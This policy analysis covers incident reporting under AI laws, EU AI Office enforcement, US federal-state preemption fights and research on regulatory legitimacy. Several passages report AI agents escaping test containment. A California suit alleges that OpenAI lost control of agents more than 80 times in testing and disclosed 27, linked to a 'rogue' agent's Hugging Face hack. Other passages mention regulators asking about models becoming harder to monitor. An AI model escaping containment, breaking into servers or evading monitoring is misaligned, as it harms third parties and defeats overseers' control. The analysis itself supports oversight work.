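The Institute would also require reports of near misses and other events that the developer considers important for public safety. It argues that this broad category creates little legal uncertainty because it depends on the developer's own opinion. But the requirement would be hard to enforce, because the state would have to prove that the developer thought an event was important and did not report it.

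A better definition would not help much if the reports contained little information. Current law requires a developer to give only the date, a brief description, the reason the law covers the incident, and whether internal use of a model played a part. The Institute wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony, and wants developers to preserve evidence for five years. GovAI sees a similar weakness in Europe, where the rules do not require an independent investigation after a report.

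### The AI Office starts asking questions

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code, and seek fines. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before that date as very cooperative.

In its first formal requests for information, on 24 August, the AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler infers that the office expects providers to have already checked whether they meet the criteria, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told a scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including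 whether models run in environments they cannot escape, as well as external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

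In practice, the requests may settle part of the dispute over models still in testing. A company that answers detailed questions about how it contains unreleased models would find it harder to argue later that the AI Office has no authority over the subject. A company that refuses would risk a fine but could take the dispute to court. Other developers would learn something from either outcome, though a ruling could take years.

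The AI Office has few people for this work, with 36 in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different parties warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported further criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

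The AI Office has so few staff that it depends on what companies and insiders tell it. It has opened whistleblower and complaint tools, which could raise its chance of hearing about an incident that the developer has kept quiet. In the earlier calculation, raising that chance from 25% to 50% would double the expected cost of silence from 4 to 8, and the company would then report even if the definition stayed the same.

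The Commission followed up in November with more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a news report summarised by Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, how each company had changed its safety practices in response, and about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A civil society letter the same month urged the EU to build its own capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

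If the companies answer fully, the Commission could compare the number of incidents with the number of reports and get a first measure of how many incidents went unreported. It would have to decide which incidents were serious enough to count, and publishing those decisions would show other developers what it considers serious.

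## Disputes over who may regulate

The AI Office could end much of the doubt about what counts as a serious incident by publishing a definition. A regulator can't settle a dispute over its own authority this way, because companies doubt whether its answers have legal force. Only a court or a legislature can settle such a dispute, and either may take years.

A dispute over who may regulate can leave a company with different rules from two authorities. Complying with both is often expensive but possible. For example, California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give it 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. The problem is more serious when obeying one authority means breaking the other's rule, because the company can no longer comply with both by following the stricter one.

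A company may also face a single, clear rule that a court could strike down after the company has paid to comply. In the earlier worked example, a company that must take 10 units of care or pay a penalty of 15 takes all 10. If it thinks there is an even chance that a court will strike down the rule first, the expected penalty falls to 7.5 and the company takes no care. It complies only if it gives the rule at least a two in three chance of surviving, or one in three if the penalty is 30. The rule's text hasn't changed, but the company now expects that there may be no rule at all, so its expectations about content have changed too. Jurisdictional disputes are therefore a less clean test of the effects of unsettled rules than they first appear.

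### Washington against the states

Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI law, and states have moved to regulate AI themselves. Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. That year House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described another attempt in November.

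President Trump then acted on his own, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, because only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations based on them override state law. The order therefore relied on lawsuits, federal funding and a request for new legislation.

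The Attorney General set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Justice Department memo creating it argued that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. That is a fair complaint about laws on hiring software, which thousands of small companies sell, but it is weaker for frontier safety laws because California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

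The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws and pass them to the task force by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It was also supposed to make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications* puts that part at more than $20 billion, almost half of the program's original budget.

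The states then waited for the conditions. Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* reports that the official in charge said in March that the agency needed more time. The Commerce Secretary told senators in April that he hoped to finish within two months. In June, members of Congress called the delay unlawful in a letter published by Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026). Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, written that summer, found it still unclear how the department would carry out the threat. A governor deciding whether to sign an AI bill could not tell whether it would cost the state money. That may have discouraged some states from legislating, but nobody has measured this.

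### Colorado's moving law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI systems in 2024. It would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination by software used for hiring, lending and similar decisions. Legislators postponed its start date from February 2026 to 30 June.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a state AI law, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, apparently the first time it had tried to invalidate such a law. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because preventing unequal outcomes would push companies to take race and sex into account. If a court agreed, companies would face a true conflict between state and federal law, not just duplicate paperwork.

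Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the state's AI Act against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request for an injunction. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, everyone else had to keep following the case to find out whether and how to comply. The law firm Proskauer told employers to prepare as though the law would start on 30 June, while watching for a ruling that might free them from it. The advice was sensible but costly to follow, and xAI, which had sued, was in a better position than the companies that had prepared to comply.

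Neither the court nor the federal government settled the matter in time. On 14 May Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains that the new law will require companies to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, and to give reasons within 30 days if the decision is unfavorable. Through the end of 2029, the attorney general must let a company fix a violation before seeking penalties. Litigation over what remains was continuing in October.

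The replacement law was more lenient, so a company that had ignored the 2024 version lost nothing, while one that had built a full risk-management program wasted part of the expense. Federal pressure was only one cause of the change, since industry had criticised the law from the start and the state had postponed it before xAI sued. The dispute continued even after the repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal singled out the Colorado law two months after its repeal.

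### Where the other state laws stand

| Law | Start date | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | Signed but not yet in force |
| Colorado's 2024 act, on high-risk systems | February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | Repealed before it applied |
| Colorado's replacement act | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force, litigation continuing |
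| Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools | 1 August 2026 | In force, with xAI appealing |

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report certain incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The Justice Department chose Colorado's law as its first target instead, perhaps because it could present that law's ban on discrimination as a demand for ideological output. That argument doesn't fit a duty to publish a safety plan, so to challenge SB 53 the department would have to rely on another, such as the claim that one state may not regulate commerce across the whole country.

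California's SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept a developer's compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. This reduces the risk of conflicting state and federal rules without a court ruling. New York amended the RAISE Act after passing it, bringing it closer to California's law, but kept its much shorter reporting deadline.

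The Minnesota case shows that waiting to sue can also hurt a company in court. xAI challenged the state's ban on tools that turn ordinary photographs into nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. It sued on 27 July, about three months after the law passed and days before it took effect. The judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because of that delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. A developer that doubts a state's authority therefore has reason to sue early, so these disputes should reach court sooner than questions about an undefined term.

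### What frontier developers did

Developers largely complied with the parts of SB 53 that the public could check. Most of the leading ones had voluntarily published a safety framework before the law existed, so complying took little extra work. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, days after the executive order. A small chance of enforcement is enough to secure compliance when it is this easy, so this record is weak evidence of how developers would treat a burdensome state duty of doubtful validity.

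One early accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards promised in its own framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The disagreement was over a document OpenAI had written, so the federal challenge to state laws had no bearing on it.

Outsiders can't tell how well developers have met the reporting duty, because California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, the first due in 2027.

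Developers lobbied, funded political campaigns and, in xAI's case, went to court over who should regulate them. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz financed Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for a single national rule. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although it said it would prefer a federal standard. It later gave $20 million to a group that opposes Leading the Future's campaign.

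None of these companies publicly refused to follow a state frontier law because its validity was in doubt. Their conduct is consistent with thinking that Congress may replace the state rules, complying in the meantime, and lobbying over the replacement. The harm is easier to see in Colorado, where preparing early was expensive and many of the companies were too small to sue or lobby on their own.

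### Congress after the midterms

The most serious attempt to settle the dispute by law began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft. It proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws on frontier models, the latest of which had just passed in Illinois. The time limit would have let Congress correct a poor law, but it would also have left developers unsure whether state rules would return in 2029.

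Seven weeks later the pair introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. According to a release carried by Capitol Releases, it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new office in the Commerce Department. The sponsors narrowed the override of state law, which helped win over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters praised the bill for replacing a patchwork of rules with uniform standards.

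Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would still displace state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The strength of the first objection depends on what replaces those safeguards. The bill's audits go beyond what SB 53 requires, so the public could get a stronger and clearer rule for frontier developers. The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

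The bill has three sponsors from each party, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still lists it as pending in committee. By late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) gave Congress little chance of acting on AI before the November elections. Democrats then won both chambers. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

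Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also survive a veto by a president who favors light regulation. The likely result is a compromise or no law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, although a federal standard is possible. A developer planning for 2027 should therefore assume that the state laws will apply.

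### Overlaps in the European Union

Several laws can cover the same product in Europe, which creates difficulty for authorities even though they rarely deny each other's right to regulate. ChatGPT runs on a general-purpose model, so the AI Act's model rules apply to OpenAI. ChatGPT can also search the web, which brings in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines.

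The Commission can place a search engine in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. A service in that tier must assess and reduce the risks it creates for society, such as harm to elections or to users' mental health. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for breaches of the AI Act's model rules.

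The Digital Services Act could be read to cover all of ChatGPT or only its search feature. On the narrow reading, a conversation about an election would be covered when ChatGPT looks something up but not when it answers from memory, though the user may not notice the difference. OpenAI could reasonably adopt either reading when deciding what to include in its risk assessment.

EU lawmakers anticipated part of the overlap between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Under the AI Act's preamble, a provider whose model is built into one of the largest platforms or search engines can be presumed to have met the matching AI Act duties if it manages risk under the Digital Services Act. The presumption fails if significant risks appear that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover, such as an AI agent breaking into other companies' servers. The Commission enforces both laws against the largest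 services, so it could resolve most of the doubt by publishing a single interpretation of the two. No US institution could do the same for federal and state law.

The AI Omnibus divided supervision more clearly between the AI Office and the national authorities. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office generally supervises both, with exceptions for national authorities in fields such as policing, border control and finance. When a company builds on someone else's model, a national authority supervises the system and the AI Office supervises the model.

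A small firm's recruitment tool, built on a large developer's model, might reject qualified women because of a fault in the model. To finish its investigation, the national authority may need information that only the developer holds. The AI Act lets it request that information from the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to respond. This is slow, but the firm knows from the start which authority it answers to. The arrangement will work badly if either office is short of staff, but that would be a weakness in enforcement, not a dispute over authority.

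### Twenty years of doubt about American wetlands

The dispute over federal power under the US Clean Water Act lasted long enough to leave a measurable record. Filling in a wetland covered by the Act requires a federal permit. In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about which wetlands are covered, and no opinion won a majority, which left regulators and landowners with two competing tests.

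In March 2008 the head of enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency described in an internal memo how uncertainty over the agency's jurisdiction had affected its enforcement of the Clean Water Act. Between July 2006 and December 2007, regional offices had decided against formal enforcement in 304 cases because they were unsure of their jurisdiction. They had given 147 more a lower priority, and defendants had disputed the agency's jurisdiction in 61. The figures overstate how many real violations went unpunished, since some of those sites would have been outside the Act under any settled reading, but they still show that officials held back because they doubted their authority.

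The definition of the independent effect holds enforcement constant, but in the wetlands cases the unclear rule weakened the regulator. A study that controlled for the number of enforcement actions would therefore omit this part of the harm from unsettled authority and understate the total.

Later administrations kept changing which waters the federal government could regulate. For a time, a newer federal definition applied in 22 states and an older one in the other 28, because courts had suspended the newer rule in only some states. Simon Greenhill and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2024 that the Clean Water Act protected about two-thirds of American streams under the 2006 ruling and less than half under a 2020 rule. The content of the rules therefore changed along with the uncertainty about them, and the wetlands record, like Colorado's, can't separate the effects of the two.

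Landowners had one advantage over AI developers. They could ask the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues the permits, for a written decision on a particular site, and that decision normally stood for five years. Greenhill and colleagues used 150,000 of these decisions for their estimates. A favourable decision protected the owner for a while even if a court or a new administration changed the limits of federal jurisdiction. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act gives a developer the right to a comparable ruling on whether it has to report an incident.

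### Whether a second authority is a useful fallback

Rival authorities may also protect the public when one of them fails. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Congress had passed no law covering it, and state officials had decided that SB 53 did not require a report. The suit relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law and the doctrine of public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

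The investigation has already produced information about incidents at OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the state wants a court to force OpenAI to change its practices. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

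This fallback is weak because it comes late and rests on very general words. No developer could have learned from a ban on "unfair" practices how to isolate a test environment. The penalties are also small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The orders the state is seeking and its claim to any profits from the conduct would matter far more to OpenAI than the fines.

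A second authority can also raise the chance of discovery. In the earlier example, a company that was 40% sure it had to report an incident stayed silent because the AI Office had only a 25% chance of finding out. If another authority investigates independently with the same 25% chance and shares what it finds, the combined chance is about 44%. The expected cost of silence then rises from 4 to 7, above the 5 that reporting costs, so the company reports. But if each authority assumes the other is watching and each one's chance falls to 12%, the combined chance is only 23% and the company stays silent.

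Lawmakers can also prevent states, in advance, from stepping in when federal regulation falls short. The Environmental Law Institute found in 2013 that 36 states had laws that could stop their agencies from protecting waters that federal law no longer covered. A broad federal override of state AI laws would similarly keep states from filling the gap if federal officials then did little.

Federal and state governments are both building enforcement capacity. The Justice Department created a second task force in November 2026 to coordinate its cases against AI misuse (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). Two weeks later, New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce state AI laws and investigate harms (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). The damage comes from conflicting federal and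 state rules, since a company suffers no injustice when two prosecutors pursue the same fraud under settled laws. Congress could remove most of that damage by overriding only the state rules written for frontier models, leaving general laws like California's in place for cases nobody foresaw.

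## Whether unsettled rules cost regulators their legitimacy

In the Colorado and wetlands disputes, unsettled authority changed what companies and officials did, but their conduct doesn't show whether anyone thought less of the authorities. There are two reasons to expect that people would. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that law loses its claim to obedience when it is unclear, constantly changing or impossible to follow. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people obey authorities whose procedures they find fair, and an authority that leaves companies guessing may not seem fair.

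### Fuller's eight tests

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller told the story of King Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex first decides cases without any general rules, then writes a code and keeps it secret. Later versions are retroactive, unintelligible, contradictory, impossible to obey or always changing. When he finally writes a good code, he ignores it in his judgments. Fuller turned each failure into a test and argued that a system that completely fails any one of them isn't a legal system, whatever its ruler's aims.

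Fuller saw law as an arrangement in which officials undertake to judge people by published rules and people owe obedience in return. He thought nobody could reasonably owe obedience to a rule that was secret, unintelligible, or introduced only after they had acted. The table applies his tests to the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents with models, which took effect in August 2025 without a definition of "serious incident" written for models.

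| Fuller's test | The duty to report serious incidents |
|---|---|
| General | Passes, since it covers every provider of a systemic-risk model |
| Published | Passes, though advice that officials give in private meetings would not |
| Not retroactive | At risk if the Commission applies a later definition to earlier incidents |
| Clear | Partly fails, because lawmakers wrote the definition for systems |
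| Free of contradictions | Passes |
| Possible to obey | Passes, since a provider in doubt can report |
| Stable | Passes so far |
| Applied as written | Doubtful, because the Commission reads the duty more broadly than its wording |

The duty is therefore a flawed law, but far from Fuller's total failure. The high-risk rules came closer. If they had started in August 2026, some providers of biometric systems would have needed approval from outside assessors when hardly any existed. Postponing the rules made them possible to obey but less stable. Fuller expected his tests to conflict like this, and thought lawmakers could only aim to satisfy most of them as well as possible.

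H. L. A. Hart, then Britain's leading legal philosopher, objected that Fuller's principles are principles of effective rule-making, not of morality, and that a wicked government could follow them all. Even if Hart is right, unclear law still works badly. The greater difficulty is that Fuller explains when law *deserves* obedience, whereas legitimacy here means people's belief that it does. A developer might never notice that a rule fails one of Fuller's tests, or might notice and still accept the AI Office's authority. Whether unsettled rules weaken that belief is a question for surveys and experiments.

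### Fair procedures and obedience

Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) draws on telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and second interviews with 804 of them a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking everyday laws less often, even after he accounted for their fear of being caught. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether they felt fairly treated, and less on whether they got the result they wanted.

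Tyler and Jason Sunshine found a similar pattern in two surveys of New Yorkers, one of 483 people and one of 1,653, published in 2003. Later work in this tradition usually describes four things people want from a fair procedure: a chance to speak, neutral decisions, respectful treatment, and officials whose motives they can trust.

These surveys show that the beliefs go together, but not which causes which. People who already trust the police may judge the same traffic stop as fairer than others would. In their 2017 review, *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that researchers had firmly established the association but had not shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law.

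Randomised trials can test causation, and their results are mixed. In Queensland, Australia, police officers at a randomly chosen half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations followed a script that explained the purpose of the test and invited drivers' views. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, although only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire. When researchers tried the same idea in Scotland, drivers' trust and satisfaction fell.

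David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) ran a larger trial at 120 high-crime locations in three American cities. Officers trained in fair procedure made over 60% fewer arrests than officers without the training, and recorded crime at their locations was 14% lower, but residents' opinions of police legitimacy did not clearly change. People's behavior can evidently improve without the change in belief that Tyler's theory says should cause the improvement.

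### Taxpayers, farmers and companies

Most of this research concerns individuals dealing with police officers. Tax is a closer comparison to AI oversight because it involves detailed rules, professional advisers and long delays. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of Australians invested in mass-marketed schemes that promised large deductions. The tax office let the deductions stand for years, then disallowed them from 1998, going back up to six years, and added penalties and interest.

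Kristina Murphy surveyed 2,292 of these investors for *The Role of Trust in Nurturing Compliance* (2004). Those who thought the tax office had acted unfairly trusted it less, and those with less trust were more inclined to resist its decisions. Many had taken its years of silence as approval. The survey took place after the dispute began, so it cannot show how far trust had fallen, and people facing large bills were bound to be angry.

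Still, the AI Office could repeat this sequence. If it ignores unreported incidents for two years and then fines developers under a definition it has just adopted, those developers could make the same complaint. Saying publicly that the question is still open would largely prevent this, and can also stop lawyers' readings from drifting.

In surveys about tax, social security and policing, Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009) found that fair treatment mattered more for compliance among people who doubted the legitimacy of the law itself. A regulator with an unfinished rule may therefore gain more than others from being courteous, consistent and open about its reasons. The AI Office's cooperative approach in the first year was perhaps better suited to the situation than its critics think, at least for providers that wanted to comply.

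There is less evidence from businesses. Søren Winter and Peter May surveyed 1,562 Danish farmers about environmental rules and found that knowing the rules was critical to following them, alongside a sense of duty and fear of penalties. Unclear rules can therefore reduce compliance even if nobody's opinion of the regulator changes. In Israel, Barak Ariel (2012) randomly assigned 4,395 companies to receive a letter appealing to their conscience, a letter threatening enforcement, or no special letter. Neither letter raised tax compliance. This suggests that companies may not respond to an authority as individuals do, though an appeal to conscience isn't the same as fair procedure.

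### Delay, and the reason for it

A late decision can still satisfy all four parts of fair procedure, because officials can consult everyone and treat companies alike but take too long. A delay granted to please an industry violates neutrality and casts doubt on the officials' motives, so Tyler's theory predicts that it will do more damage to their legitimacy.

Some evidence suggests that people mind delay less than one might expect. Allan Lind and colleagues (1990) interviewed 286 people whose personal-injury claims had ended in a trial, arbitration or settlement. Whether claimants thought the process was fair had little to do with how long the case had taken and more to do with their expectations. On this evidence, a regulator that promises an answer in six months and takes twelve could lose more trust than one that promises an answer in twelve months and delivers it on time.

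The Commission raised expectations that the AI Act would apply on schedule. On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause, blaming "unclear, overlapping" regulations, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported. The next day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there was "no grace period" and "no pause", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The rules for general-purpose models started on time that August, but less than five months after Regnier's statement, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

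Campaigners had expected the postponement. In a letter of 9 July 2025, described in Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, 43 associations worried about "growing pressure" for a pause. After the May 2026 deal, nine organisations complained in Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) that the final text "emboldens industry lobbying". In *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, the French AI safety organisation CeSIA called the postponement a dangerous precedent and said the Commission had blamed late standards without mentioning that it could write common specifications instead. This last criticism is the strongest because it tests the official reason for the delay instead of guessing at motives.

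The suspicion grew when the Commission appointed Siemens' chair, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as its envoy for industrial AI. The appointment came weeks after Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the AI rules, according to Haeck's *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (2026). Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reported that the post is unpaid and that Snabe agreed to suspend his membership of the advisory boards of two technology companies.

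These groups also object that the delay leaves people without the Act's protections for longer, and they might have objected almost as strongly if nobody had lobbied for it. No published study appears to have separated the two complaints by measuring trust in a regulator before and after it missed a deadline, reversed itself or postponed a law. An inexpensive experiment could separate them. Researchers could tell every participant that a safety rule will start sixteen months late, attribute the delay to unfinished standards for some and to industry lobbying for others, and compare how much each group trusts the regulator.

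### What surveys of trust measure

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports on a 2025 survey of more than 28,000 people in 25 countries. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Trust in people's own country had a median of 55% and ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, according to IT-Online.

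The EU therefore had a clear lead in the year its Code of Practice was late. But the answers seem to reflect what people think of the EU in general. In Poland, 61% of those who viewed the EU favourably trusted it on AI, against 17% of those who did not. In Germany, the figure was 43% among supporters of the far-right AfD and 78% among everyone else. Few of these people were probably thinking about the AI Act's guidelines.

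*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that distrust rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Federal AI rules were unfinished for both groups, but the presidency had changed hands in between, which suggests that the overall rise was not simply a loss of faith in a government with no comprehensive AI law.

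Measured trust also depends heavily on the survey. Pew found in 2025 that 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* cites a figure of 31% from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the lowest of the countries compared. A missed deadline would probably move opinion by much less than this 13-point gap, so only a survey that repeats the same question could detect the effect.

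According to the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), the EU's general opinion poll surveyed 26,445 people in the weeks before the AI Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025, ending on 5 November, and 26,415 the following March and April. Pagnoncelli (2026), in *Europeans caught between trust and the need for protection*, reports that average confidence in the EU was rising in the second poll. Trust in national governments was almost unchanged at 37%, according to the Jacques Delors Institute (2026). Lo Nostro reported for Reuters that it was 36% in spring 2025, compared with 52% for the EU.

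This rules out a collapse in trust, but little else. If one European in ten had heard of the postponement and trust within that group fell by five points, overall trust would fall by half a point. Sampling error can produce a gap of almost a point between two polls of this size, so the fall would be undetectable. Wars and rising prices, which Pagnoncelli thinks are turning Europeans back to the EU, would also outweigh it.

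In a 2026 survey, 80% of Europeans wanted AI development to be carefully regulated even if this constrains developers, according to the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). People can support having rules and still have a low opinion of those who write them. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) reports from the same survey that 51% thought the EU protected their digital rights well, up from 44% a year earlier. The rise came while AI Act deadlines were being missed, though digital rights cover much more than AI.

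None of these surveys isolates the effect of unfinished rules. They also cover the public, while the AI Office most needs the respect of the executives and lawyers at a few developers. Nobody has published a survey of those executives and lawyers.

### Critics of the AI Office, and the Commission's reply

Politicians and campaigners have said a lot about the Commission's standing in 2026. Their statements are evidence of what informed people think, but not of how common their views are or what caused them.

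Criticism from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, is telling because he belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Uuk recounts that after the Hugging Face breach, Voss said on a podcast that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing technology. The Turkish press also covered his complaint (Haberler, *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi*, 2026). Voss also thought the Commission had neglected who is liable when AI causes harm. The Commission had withdrawn its proposed liability directive, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, who wants new legislation.

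In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, together with two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they asked the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step available to it, from evaluating models to fines and removal from the market. They also supported a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

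The signatories want the Act and the Code of Practice enforced in full, so they evidently think the rules are finished enough to enforce. Voss's main complaint was also about enforcement and speed. This testimony is better evidence that weak enforcement lowers respect for the AI Office than that undefined terms do. However, the office will find it harder to punish anyone for not reporting a serious incident if it can't say what counts as one.

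Business leaders are unhappy for the opposite reason. In October, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists published The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), a letter to EU leaders whose first priority was "Simplification over Suffocation". Any change that restored the Commission's standing with one of these groups could lower it with the other.

The Commission responds that it is settling the rules and enforcing them. A spokesperson quoted in The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) said that the AI Omnibus "sets a clear implementation timeline" and strengthens protection by banning "nudification" apps. Regnier told Euronews that the Commission was "fully behind the AI Act". Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, promised to keep enforcing the Act and argued that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

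Fixed dates are clearer than the months of negotiation that preceded them, but the Commission started those negotiations with a proposal that had no fixed start date. The Commission's record on enforcement is better, since the AI Office began using its new powers within about three weeks.

### The cost of a hasty answer

An authority can also lose respect by settling rules too quickly. The AI Omnibus settled the dates for the high-risk rules within about eight months, but in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, the signatories called the law "procedurally deeply flawed" and said the Commission had not followed basic democratic procedures. They also objected that it went far beyond the technical changes it was supposed to make.

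A laboratory study supports the idea that being heard matters in its own right. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) gave 179 students a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, when their comments could change nothing, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand found the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still found it fairer than those who never commented did. Regulators who issue a provisional definition and consult afterwards might therefore keep part of the benefit of consulting first. Professional lobbyists and campaigners would probably be harder to satisfy than students with a consultation that could change nothing.

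However, consultation does not explain most of the Commission's delay. Its guidelines on high-risk systems will be roughly eleven months late even if it keeps to its current plan, and the public consultation took only nine weeks. Officials also need time to read the replies, but the draft was already more than three months overdue when the consultation opened.

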